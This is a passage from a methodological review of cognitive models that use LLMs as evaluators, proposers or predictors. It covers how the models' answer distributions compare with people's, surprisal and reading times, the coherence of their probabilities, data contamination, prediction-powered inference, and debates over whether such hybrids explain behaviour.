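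The models' typical answers were close to people's when people thought the event very likely or very unlikely. They did not match well for events in between, because the models rarely gave values near the middle of the scale. The models' answers almost always varied less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on every item. When 30 new participants rated a sample of 30 items, their average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.98, so the mismatch was not due to unreliable human data.

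The models' answers may vary less than people's partly because 30 runs of one LLM are more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people, and one person's answers would probably vary less too. The lack of middling answers is harder to explain this way because it also affected the models' medians, while other people reproduced the human medians well across the whole scale.

Kamath and colleagues tried several remedies on the smaller sample. At higher temperatures, the models often produced endless random tokens before their answers varied as much as people's. Prompts that described different personas had little effect. More reasoning did not significantly change the median answer on any item. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distributions closer to people's, but the distributions from another group of people were closer still.

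In the reference game, GPT-3.5's predictions varied too much from item to item, whereas these models' answers to each item vary too little. LLMs can also respond too little to differences between items. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of scenarios before and after rewording that changed their meaning. Human ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, GPT-4's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. So a modeller can't correct an LLM by assuming that it always exaggerates or always understates the differences.

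A smaller α would help if the only problem were that LLMs put too much probability on their top answer. Binz and colleagues found that LLMs fit human choices less well after developers train them as assistants, and they tested whether this problem was the only cause. If the training only sharpened the probabilities, the top answer would stay the same and match people's choices as often as before. It matched them less often, so sharper probabilities can't be the whole explanation. The loss of fit was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, the subjects of most of the hybrids. It also grew from an average of 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

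The base models improved from one generation to the next, so newer LLMs are not simply less human-like. However, many of the strongest LLMs are available only as assistants, and researchers cannot get log-probabilities from most reasoning models. They can instead run a model many times and estimate the distribution from its answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran their models of indirect remarks 10 or 20 times per item, because each run produces a single answer rather than a probability for every answer. This method works with any LLM, but ten runs can easily miss an answer that one person in ten would give.

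Adding a symbolic step does not always correct the spread either. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) added RSA to LLMs in a guessing game with a scale from 0 to 100. This brought the LLM's distribution closer to people's in some cases but made little difference in others. One reason is that RSA multiplies and rescales the probabilities it receives, so it has little to redistribute when the LLM puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

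### Newer models on conditions

LLMs do better at predicting how one condition will differ from another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, such as an overall difference between two conditions. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, where the size or direction of one effect depends on another factor. The results for interactions may matter more, because cognitive theories often make their most distinctive predictions about them.

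*Beyond Averages* (2026) found a similar mixture of success and failure in a shopping task with different combinations of brands and promotions. For brand choice, the differences between conditions in several LLMs' answers correlated with the human differences at more than 0.85. For the quantity people would buy, the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.77. But for whether to buy at all, most LLMs either gave the same answer every time or reversed the human pattern.

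Even on quantity, where the LLMs had some success, none matched the spread of human answers as well as a baseline that ignored the conditions and used the overall human distribution. The LLMs' answers moved in the right direction between conditions, but within each condition they gave nearly the same answer each time. Like the GPT-3.5 result, this shows that a model can get the averages about right without predicting how people's answers vary.

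### Newer models on individuals

A model could match the distribution of answers for every item and still be wrong about every person. If 53% of answers in the interpretation task are the target, each person might choose it about half the time, or about half the people might choose it every time. Earlier studies of such games found that people differ consistently, with some taking words literally and others reasoning about the speaker. The models in Franke and colleagues' experiment do not distinguish between participants.

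Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured individual differences by splitting each person's answer into two parts:

answer = average human answer to the item + the person's deviation from that average

Suppose three people rate something 60, 70 and 80. A model that predicts 70 for everyone and a model that predicts 50, 70 and 90 both have an average error of 6.7 points, but only the second distinguishes between the individuals, and it ranks them correctly. Because average error does not reflect this difference, the researchers also calculated how much of the variation in people's deviations each LLM accounted for.

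They did this for four public datasets. The table also compares each LLM's accuracy with that of a baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers to the same item. The accuracy measures differ between rows.

| Data | Spread of LLM's answers relative to people's | Variation in deviations explained | LLM's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies with people who had answered earlier surveys | 0.63 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
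| Survey of about 2,000 people | 0.58 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Social science experiments | 0.49 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| US election survey | 0.99 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

The baseline has an advantage because it uses human answers to the question it predicts, which a researcher with a new question would not have. But the comparison shows that an LLM can look accurate without distinguishing between people. In the 18 new studies, the LLM's average answers correlated with people's at 0.77 across items, so it was much better at predicting what people in general would say than how individuals differed.

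The weak results for individuals are not explained by people answering inconsistently. The roughly 2,000 survey participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and about 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. The LLM accounted for only about a tenth of what a perfect predictor could have explained. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions rather than a tendency to give high or low answers throughout.

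More information about each person improved the predictions slightly. In the 18 new studies, the variation explained by GPT-4.1 rose from 0.1% with no description of the person to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with full records of earlier surveys. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. Binz and colleagues found almost no benefit from describing participants in psychology experiments, even in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

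A model can come closer to the spread of human answers while getting worse at predicting the answers themselves. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's survey answers. After fine-tuning, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it captured less than half as much of the question-specific variation between people, and the correlation between its average answers and people's fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

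The conflict can also run the other way, as *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) reports for questions about vaccine safety. If a model has little information about a person, its most accurate guess is usually close to the average, so its guesses vary less than people's answers. On two questions, predictions from a conventional statistical model given six facts about each person had only 71% and 83% of the human variance. Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were similar, at 91% and 76%, but GPT-5.4-mini's had only about a quarter of the human variance on both. Of the respondents, 43% had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but Gemini 3 Flash gave this answer for 28% and GPT-5.4-mini for 5%.

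## Conditions for trusting a neural component

The LLMs in those comparisons made predictions on their own. In a hybrid model, the other components can hide an LLM's errors, so a good overall fit is weaker evidence that the LLM is right. A modeller therefore needs to check the neural part separately.

### How a free parameter can hide an error

Suppose people choose between two drinks, and the better one has a utility advantage of 1. They choose it 80% of the time. With two options, the softmax becomes

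P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × advantage))

and α has to be ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to give 80%. Now suppose an LLM evaluator wrongly reports an advantage of 3. When the modeller fits α to the same choices, it falls to 0.46, and the model again predicts 80%. The fit is just as good as before. The error appears only in a new condition, where the true advantage is 2:

| Evaluator | Fitted α | Prediction when the true advantage is 1 | Prediction when it is 2 |
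|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the true advantage | 1.39 | 80% | 94% |
| Reports 3 both times | 0.46 | 80% | 80% |
| Reports three times the true advantage | 0.46 | 80% | 94% |

The evaluator in the last row does no harm, because α corrects for the scale. Adding a constant to every score also does not change the softmax output. An error that differs between conditions does cause harm, and no value of α can remove it.

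A modeller can catch such an error by estimating α in one condition and keeping it fixed in the next, or by comparing the evaluator's scores with human ratings before building the model. Correlation is a reasonable measure here because it, too, ignores scale and constants. But a high correlation over all items can hide one condition in which the scores barely vary.

### A stated linking hypothesis

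A hybrid model needs two linking hypotheses. The familiar one maps the model's final output onto a human response. The other, which modellers often leave unstated, maps the LLM's output onto a quantity inside the model. For example, an LLM might rate soda at 40 out of 100 for a customer who wanted iced tea. Treating that rating as a utility assumes that the step from 40 to 50 matters as much to the customer as the step from 80 to 90.

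Shah and colleagues place the linking hypothesis within a four-stage framework for comparing LLMs with people. They illustrate it with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people work out which shape completes a grid:

1. **Adapt the task.** Researchers replaced the shapes with digits so that an LLM could process them as text. The new version has to keep the relations, wrong options and levels of difficulty that make the original informative.
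2. **State the linking hypothesis.** The researcher decides which output of the LLM corresponds to which human measure.
3. **Compare the LLM with people.** The comparison should cover the contrasts that separate rival theories, such as how errors increase with the complexity of a puzzle, as well as average accuracy.
4. **Compare several models.** The researcher varies the LLM, its training or the format of the puzzles to find out which features the match depends on, and includes simple statistical baselines and established cognitive models.

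The first three stages can show only that one model matches people in one setting, and the fourth begins to show why it does. Tsvilodub and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the parts of the café model one at a time.

For the second stage, Shah and colleagues discuss four kinds of linking hypothesis:

| Link | Output of the LLM | Human measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Distance between internal representations | Judgements of how typical or similar things are, response times | The result depends on the layer and the measure of distance |
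| Surprisal | Negative logarithm of a word's probability | Reading or response times | Different LLMs and layers give different values |
| Prompting | Replies to the participants' instructions | Choices and ratings | The replies may reflect the wording or a habit of saying yes |
| Reasoning traces | Length or structure of the text written before the answer | Response times, mental effort | The text may not reflect how the LLM reached its answer |

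Reasoning traces are the newest of these links. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that an LLM's internal state can already contain the answer before the written reasoning starts. When it does, the length of the trace may have more to do with style than with difficulty. Traces are still perhaps the most tempting of these links, because a longer trace looks like harder thinking.

Most hybrids obtain judgements by prompting the language model. Researchers using these hybrids can test the link by obtaining the same judgement another way, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

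### Surprisal and reading times

The best-studied linking hypothesis is that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. To test it, researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as word length. They then add an LLM's surprisal and measure how much the log-likelihood improves.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) found that better language models gave worse predictions of human reading times. It compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion weights, on reading times from 181 people who read stories and 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model improved the predictions most, and the fit got worse as the models got larger.

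Names were a large part of the problem. A large model can predict "Presley" after "Elvis" almost perfectly, so the word's surprisal is very low, but people tend to slow down at names. For names, other nouns and adjectives, average surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models.

These results also show a parameter compensating for a component. Larger models give lower surprisals overall, so the regression multiplies them by a larger coefficient. This helps on average, but it makes the regression overestimate how long people spend on words such as "could" and "would", for which the models' surprisals differ by less than 1 bit.

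The amount of training matters as well as model size. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, far less than any modern LLM receives. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) argues that LLMs now predict words much better than readers can, because they have more training data, remember more of it, and keep more of the current text in memory.

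Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. Readers usually move on from a word in under 250 milliseconds, probably before they have fully worked out what the preceding text means. Their speed may therefore depend on simpler statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Reading times correlated more strongly with these two statistics than with statistics based on longer sequences. During training, language models also tended to fit reading times best when their predictions most resembled such simple statistics.

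The decline with size is not universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same text and tested them on three eye-tracking data sets. The table shows how much surprisal improved the log-likelihood of total reading times. The data sets differ in size, so only values in the same row are comparable.

| Text | 14 million weights | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
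|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models were better for the novel but worse for the passages, and a middle-sized model was best for the news. A researcher who tested only one of these texts would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about model size.

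The result also depends on where in the network the researcher measures surprisal. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) computed predictions from the intermediate and last layers of 21 models. The intermediate layers of large models fitted human data at least as well as small models did. In one set of eye-tracking data, the gain in fit was 26.2 for layers 20% to 40% of the way through the network and 5.0 for the last fifth. In a slower task, where people choose which of two words can continue a sentence, the late layers fitted far better (83.2 against 3.0).

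Larger LLMs may contain human-like predictions in their earlier layers that no longer appear in their final output. But some of these networks have 64 layers, and a researcher who picks the best layer after seeing the results will overstate the fit. Researchers should choose the layer using separate data or a theory of the task, such as the idea that early layers correspond to fast responses.

### Fit at the level the hybrid uses

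The neural part has to match people at the level of detail the hybrid uses. The café model uses single items, and GPT-3.5 failed to match people at that level in the reference game. The spread of people's answers also matters, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated survey samples still understate it.

The test is a posterior predictive check at that level, and it needs enough human answers to detect a failure. If half of the people asked about an item say yes, the standard error of that share is 20 percentage points with six answers, 9 points with 30 and 5 points with 100. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) took items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements for each pair of sentences. However, an LLM's training data may include public data sets like this one.

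### Stability under changes of wording and order

People hardly notice whether a form labels its options with letters or numbers. If an LLM's answers depend on such details, the hybrid model will misrepresent the effects of formatting as features of human cognition.

In an extreme case cited in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), changes to option labels or the order of definitions altered models' answers more than 70% of the time. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) measured how well simulated participants agreed with established findings under three versions of a prompt with the same content. For DeepSeek V3.2, agreement varied by 1.3 percentage points in one study and by 13.3 in another. A stability check on one task therefore does not carry over to another, even with the same LLM.

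The evidence on option order is also mixed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a small model with 3.5 billion weights, and the model's average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *AuAu* (2026) tested newer and larger models on political attitudes and found an average change of only 0.03 on its own normalized scale. This result is encouraging, but it is an average across models, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

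The prompt is only one of many choices that can change the results. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated answers to two questionnaires using 252 reasonable configurations. These differed in which of nine LLMs was used, its temperature or amount of reasoning, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the LLM received the questions together or separately. Configurations that did well on one measure, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did badly on another, such as matching the distribution of answers. Cummins also reran a published study with 66 configurations. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have reported either a failure or a success depending on the configuration.

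A modeller should write several paraphrases and orderings of each prompt in advance, run all of them, and report the range of results, which should be small compared with the effect the model is meant to explain. If order still matters, the modeller can present each order equally often and average the results. If the modeller tunes the prompts, they should use one part of the human data for tuning and keep the rest for the test.

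An LLM can also be too stable, as GPT-4 and Centaur were in the experiment on reworded scenarios. The test should therefore include some rewordings that people treat as different.

### Probabilities that stay coherent when combined

A hybrid model often gets several probabilities from separate LLM calls and combines them using the rules of probability. The result may be meaningless if the probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

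Suppose an LLM gives a 60% probability that a customer will accept iced coffee. Asked separately, it gives a 70% probability that the customer wants a cold drink, an 80% probability of accepting if so, and a 30% probability if not. The law of total probability then requires

P(accept) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

The barista's decision could depend on which route the modeller took.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this test on seven recent LLMs. In one kind of item, the LLM was given a news source's past record and estimated, in separate calls, how likely a new report was to be true, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful and if it was not. Potash measured the gap between the direct and calculated answers in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap in the café example is 0.21.

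Some of the gap could be noise, since an LLM may answer differently when a question is reworded. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings and separated the variation between wordings from the incoherence that persisted across them.

| LLM | Average gap | Persistent incoherence | Noise from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
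| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The columns use different kinds of average, so values can be compared between LLMs within a column but not across columns. The two most coherent LLMs were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from noise, which a modeller can reduce by averaging over wordings. Averaging would not help much with Gemini. When the same LLM answered the same question in different wordings, the answers with longer reasoning were no more coherent.

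Nearly all of the LLMs' gaps were tiny when the text stated every probability. The gaps were largest, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, when the evidence was in words and the claim had several linked parts. Most situations in cognitive models are closer to this second kind.

The consistency of a model's probabilities also depends on how they are obtained. Li and colleagues asked models, in separate questions, whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When they read the probability of "yes" from the first token of Qwen3.8-27B's answer, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs the LLM rejected both the statement and its negation. When they had the LLM write out a probability, the average error fell to 0.122. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, had a lower average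 error of 0.064, but when exactly one of three labels applied, its probabilities for the three added up to an average of 1.14 instead of 1.

An LLM can pass one test of whether its probabilities are consistent and fail another. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five LLMs rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in only 0% to 10% of cases. But when a probability should have steadily risen or fallen as a quantity increased, the same LLMs got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of cases.

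Whether an LLM's probability judgements should be coherent depends on its role in the cognitive model. People's own judgements are incoherent, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes experiments in which GPT-4's judgements broke the rules of probability in much the same ways. An LLM that stands for a person's stated judgement should reproduce these errors, but one that supplies a prior or likelihood for Bayes' rule should not, because the theory assumes coherent probabilities.

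A modeller can guarantee coherent, though not necessarily accurate, answers by asking the LLM only for priors and likelihoods and calculating the other probabilities from them. On the items where Gemini was least coherent, the calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Modellers therefore need to test which numbers to ask for.

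### Stimuli absent from the training data

If an experiment is in an LLM's training data, the LLM may match human results from memory. The match will then overstate how well the LLM would do with new materials. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could accurately recall questionnaire items and how they were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a given score.

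An LLM in a hybrid should have general knowledge from its training, such as that iced coffee resembles iced tea, but not knowledge of the stimuli, the results, or the theory that the experiment tests. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) suggests searching the training data of fully open models, using materials that are very unlikely to be in a model's training data, or applying methods that detect whether a model has already processed a particular text. The safest course is usually to write new items and collect new human answers.

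*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution. The researcher defines a complete set of possible scenarios, such as every combination of colours, shapes and textures in a reference game, and tests the LLM on a random sample of them. The measured accuracy is then a fair estimate for the whole set, even if the LLM has memorized some of it, but it is not evidence about anything outside the set.

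### A fixed version of the model

When a company updates an LLM, the model's scores may change, and an α fitted to the old scores may no longer suit the new ones. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* warns that commercial models are more likely to be withdrawn or replaced. A researcher can keep the exact weights of a downloadable model.

Li and colleagues' procedure is a good example. They checked that their copy of Qwen was identical to the official release. Jev runs only on its developer's servers, so they instead recorded the version reported with each of its 3,360 responses. The version was the same every time. They also sent every question to Jev twice, because even a fixed version can give slightly different answers. Jev's incoherence was about five times as large as this variation could explain.

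A modeller who has to use a commercial LLM can save every output and later rerun a sample of the prompts. Others can use the saved outputs to reproduce the analysis, but not to apply the model to new items.

### Human data for each component

Because α can compensate for errors in a neural part, each part needs its own test against human data. In the café study, this test showed that the LLM judged usefulness well and truth badly, which the overall fit could not have revealed. But the point of using an LLM was to avoid collecting such data, so the practical question is how much a small human sample can establish.

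An LLM that seems accurate enough to replace people can still give wrong estimates of an effect. Suppose an LLM rates drinks 5 points too high in one condition and 5 points too low in another. Its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the conditions is off by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which an LLM classified 90% of cases correctly. When researchers used its labels in a regression, the estimated effect was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

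Agreement on the direction of an effect is not enough either. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated foreign-policy decisions by individuals and by groups of advisers. GPT-4o reproduced the pattern of human effects in all three individual experiments and the direction in five of six group comparisons. But all of these effects came from well-known biases, and an LLM that always predicts an effect will do well on experiments that found one. Hullman and colleagues report that in a large set of replications, LLMs also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

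Statistical methods can correct an LLM instead of trusting it. In prediction-powered inference, the researcher has human answers for a few cases and LLM predictions for these and many more:

estimate = average human answer − λ × (average prediction for the human cases − average prediction for the other cases)

For example, suppose 100 people give an average rating of 60. The LLM's predictions average 66 for the same cases and 68 for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 − (66 − 68) = 62. The LLM's average was 6 points too high on the cases the researcher could check, so the formula subtracts 6 from its average of 68 on the others. A smaller λ gives the LLM's predictions less weight, and λ = 0 gives them none. The method does not require an accurate LLM, but the two sets of cases must come from the same population, and the LLM must not have been trained on them.

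So far the savings have been small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 LLM predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of participants a researcher can save is about equal to R², the share of the variation in human answers that the LLM accounts for. By this rule, the savings were small because the LLM accounted for only a little over a tenth of the variation in people's decisions. The formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 human answers.

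Prediction-powered inference corrects averages and effects, but an evaluator in a hybrid has to score one item at a time. A related method uses the human sample to learn how the LLM's error depends on an item's features, then subtracts the expected error from each new score. If ratings of 100 pairs of drinks showed that an LLM overrates alcoholic substitutes by 15 points, the modeller could subtract 15 points from its score for the Chardonnay. This works only if the new items resemble the old ones and there are enough ratings to estimate the error reliably. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher with that many human answers may no longer need the LLM. In a hybrid, though, the LLM is there to handle items that nobody has rated.

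### Which conditions apply to which role

Stability, unseen stimuli and a fixed version matter for any neural part. The other conditions depend on what it does:

| | Proposer | Evaluator | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the output stands for | A possibility that a person might consider | A score or degree of belief at one step | The probability of a person's response |
| What it should match | The range of people's ideas, including wrong ones | Human judgements of each item | The full distribution of responses |
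| When it must be coherent | When the model uses its proposal probabilities, as importance sampling does | When the model combines its outputs by the rules of probability | When its output feeds into further calculations |
| Human data for the test | Hypotheses, goals or replies that people list | Ratings of the same items | Responses kept out of training and fitting |

A proposer doesn't need well-calibrated probabilities if it covers the possibilities people consider and the model then scores them separately. Its failures are also fairly easy to notice, because the model assigns zero probability to anything people said or did that the proposer missed. A predictor's errors are also easy to see if its output is the final prediction. An evaluator's errors are the hardest to find, because its scores pass through a softmax whose α the modeller usually fits to the final choices, which can mask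 errors in the scores.

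## What a hybrid explains when one part is opaque

An LLM could pass all of these tests without helping psychologists understand why people answer as they do. Several cognitive scientists object that LLMs predict behaviour without explaining it. Most of them were writing about Centaur and other LLMs that work alone, but the objection also applies to a hybrid because one part of it is opaque.

### Prediction and explanation

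Tide tables are the standard example of prediction without explanation, and van Rooij and Guest use them in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. People could predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity causes them, and they still look up the times in a table, but nobody thinks the table explains the tides. On this view, an LLM is a compressed table of what people do in various situations, with guesses to fill the gaps. Van Rooij and Guest add that a model of one task is not yet a theory of a capacity such as reasoning or communication.

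In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur does wildly implausible things when given absurd instructions because none of the basic limits of human cognition constrain it. They doubt that psychologists would learn anything from Centaur even if it behaved like a person in such cases.

*Not Even Wrong* argues that a failed prediction by Centaur would not count against any claim about the mind. The fault might lie in the training data, the fine-tuning, the architecture or any of the 70 billion weights. Centaur could also learn to reproduce results that every serious theory of memory rules out, such as memories becoming easier to retrieve as time passes, or long lists of words being easier to remember than short ones.

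A hybrid does better here because its scaffold rules out some results. If two replies are equally long and informative, the café model can't predict that people will usually choose the less helpful one. If people do usually choose it, either the theory is wrong or the LLM rated the drinks inaccurately. The modeller can find out which by replacing the LLM's ratings with human ones, which the café researchers had. A hybrid therefore remains testable as long as human data could take the LLM's place.

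Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and identifying what produced it. Plausible reasons are weak evidence about causes even when people give them. In some experiments, researchers secretly swapped the outcome of a choice, and participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

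Wang would credit a model with an explanation only if researchers state what it is meant to explain, such as a preference, a strategy or what people pay attention to, and provide evidence that a rival model that only generates predictions and narratives could not match. That evidence might be a record of where people look, for a claim about attention, or the effect of changing what counts as a loss, for a claim about sensitivity to losses.

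The blanket experiment comes close to this standard. The café model is meant to explain how people infer a questioner's goal. A rival account is that people offer whatever resembles the requested item. But similarity to a blanket can't explain a change in people's answers when only the reason for wanting the blanket changes.

### Compression into a general pattern

In the reference game, the RSA model made one prediction for all 100 items in a condition, while GPT-3.5 made a separate prediction for each item. Franke and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason LLMs seem to explain so little. Understanding seems to require compressing many situations into one kind with a typical response. An LLM may represent such a pattern internally, but the researcher does not get a statement of the pattern from it.

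The usual defence of hybrids is that the scaffold states the pattern, and the LLM only stands in for background knowledge. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed their 2026 models this way. In the one that describes a coloured shape, ordinary code calculates how well each of the LLM's descriptions singles out the shape:

contrast = other shapes that the description does not fit / all other shapes

The theory is that speakers add detail until only one object matches. If three of the four other shapes are not blue, "blue" has a contrast of 0.75, and the code prompts the LLM for more detail. If none of the others is a blue circle, "blue circle" has a contrast of 1, and the search stops. The search also stops after five rounds.

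This defence works when the theory concerns the scaffold. The café model is about how people infer a goal from a question and then serve that goal. It isn't meant to explain why iced coffee is a better substitute for iced tea than Chardonnay is. Every theory takes some facts as given, and the hand-built version of the model took facts like this one from a survey.

The defence fails when the LLM carries out the step that needs explaining. A scaffold that only asked an LLM what the barista would say would explain nothing, however well it fitted. Such a design is tempting because, in the café results, the fit tended to improve as the LLM took over more parts.

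A readable scaffold can also be a poor theory. Tsvilodub and colleagues do not consider their description procedure a strong candidate for how people describe objects. They chose it because it is simple and needs exactly one proposer and one evaluator.

### Transfer to new populations

Franke and colleagues also think a good explanation should transfer. A researcher who knows how a new situation differs from the old one should be able to change the matching part of the model and predict the result without collecting new data. Their example is a reference game with very young children or adults with language impairments, who may consider different alternative words.

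In the game with the blue square, blue circle and green square, a listener who hears "blue" picks the blue square with probability 0.82 if α = 3. Suppose a young child does not think of shape words as alternatives to colour words. For this child, a speaker who means either blue object can only say "blue", so the probability falls to 0.5. The model makes this prediction before anyone has tested a child, but only an experiment can show whether it is right.

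An LLM tuned on adults' choices has no such part to change. A researcher could prompt it to answer as a child would, but Franke and colleagues leave open how well this works. The evidence so far is discouraging, since Binz and colleagues found that describing the participants hardly improved LLMs' predictions, even in developmental studies.

A hybrid can transfer to a new population when the populations differ in something the scaffold represents. For example, the modeller can remove shape words from the list of alternatives. But if children and adults differ in what they would accept instead of iced tea, that difference lies inside the LLM, and the modeller needs either a prompt that reproduces children's judgements or new ratings from children.

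### Many mechanisms for one fit

Van Rooij and Guest argue that neither matching behaviour nor a correlation with brain activity shows that a model works like a mind. They give the example of a digital clock and an analogue clock, which show the same time and have parts whose states correlate, but work in completely different ways. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the principle that different mechanisms can perform the same function.

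In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij compare much of cognitive science to European attempts to copy Chinese porcelain. Europeans took centuries to succeed, and one of their versions, bone china, contains ash from cattle bones. A copy with the right properties was good enough for a potter, but not for a scientist who believes that the mind computes, because different computations can produce the same answers.

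Networks can predict well by using shortcuts instead of learning the true mechanism. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) gives the example of networks trained on simulated orbits, where the mechanism was Newtonian mechanics. In psychology the true mechanism is unknown, so a shortcut is harder to recognize. Wang notes that the same choices between gambles may fit an aversion to risk, an aversion to losses, a simple heuristic or a mixture of these.

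Even a readable model can fit people's answers without describing how they reach them. A Bayesian model, for example, can do so even if nobody applies Bayes' rule in their head. An opaque part makes this problem worse because the researcher can't compare its steps with a person's.

Shah and colleagues recommend comparing different models and removing or altering their parts. This works well for finding parts that do nothing. The model of indirect remarks was nearly as accurate without the step that identifies a broken maxim, so its success is little evidence that people take that step. With Qwen as the evaluator, some versions of the café model fitted about as well as the hand-built model, so the result does not depend entirely on one company's LLM. But LLMs learn from similar text and may share errors, so human ratings are a better replacement than another LLM.

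Such tests show which parts the model needs. They can't establish that people go through the remaining steps, because a mind might reach the same answers without them. Response times, eye movements or an experiment that interferes with a single step would be more direct evidence.

### Trillions of words

A trillion words of LLM training data is 10,000 to 100,000 times the 10 to 100 million words that a human learner needs. Shah and colleagues point out that the kind of training differs too. LLMs learn to predict the next token in a fixed body of text, while children learn by interacting with people and things.

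This gap is a serious problem for a model meant to explain how people acquire language or common sense, because children can't be using a method that needs trillions of words. It matters much less for the café model, where the LLM stands for what an adult already knows, regardless of how the adult learned it.

One suggested remedy is to replace the LLM with a language model trained on about as much language as a child hears. The BabyLM challenge encourages researchers to build such models. Shah and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues, which found that language models matched human behaviour and brain activity even after a developmentally realistic amount of training. Researchers can also train many small models, change the amount or order of the text, and check whether learning changes as a theory predicts.

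However, nobody seems to have put a child-sized model into a hybrid like the café model. It would probably struggle there, because it would need to know which drinks resemble each other and how to follow written instructions. Shah and colleagues report doubts about whether direct questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, measure what small models know. A modeller could use the model's word probabilities instead, so a child-sized model looks more promising for predicting reading times than for judging usefulness. Even in the reading studies, most models fitted people best after about two billion tokens, roughly 20 times the upper estimate for a human learner. This remedy still needs research and does not yet answer the objection.

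### Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis

Another option is to use an LLM to write a readable model and then leave the LLM out of the finished model. LeGris and colleagues did this with people's wrong answers to the coloured-grid puzzles. They call their method Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis (BCSS), and it works as follows:

1. Start from a reference program that solves the puzzle correctly. The programs combine 160 basic functions, such as rotating a grid or selecting the most common colour. For about half of the puzzles, people had already written the reference program. An LLM wrote the others.
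2. Give an LLM the puzzle, the reference program and one wrong answer. Ask it to change a few lines so that the program produces that answer. The LLM gets 15 attempts, five each with a limit of two, four and eight lines.
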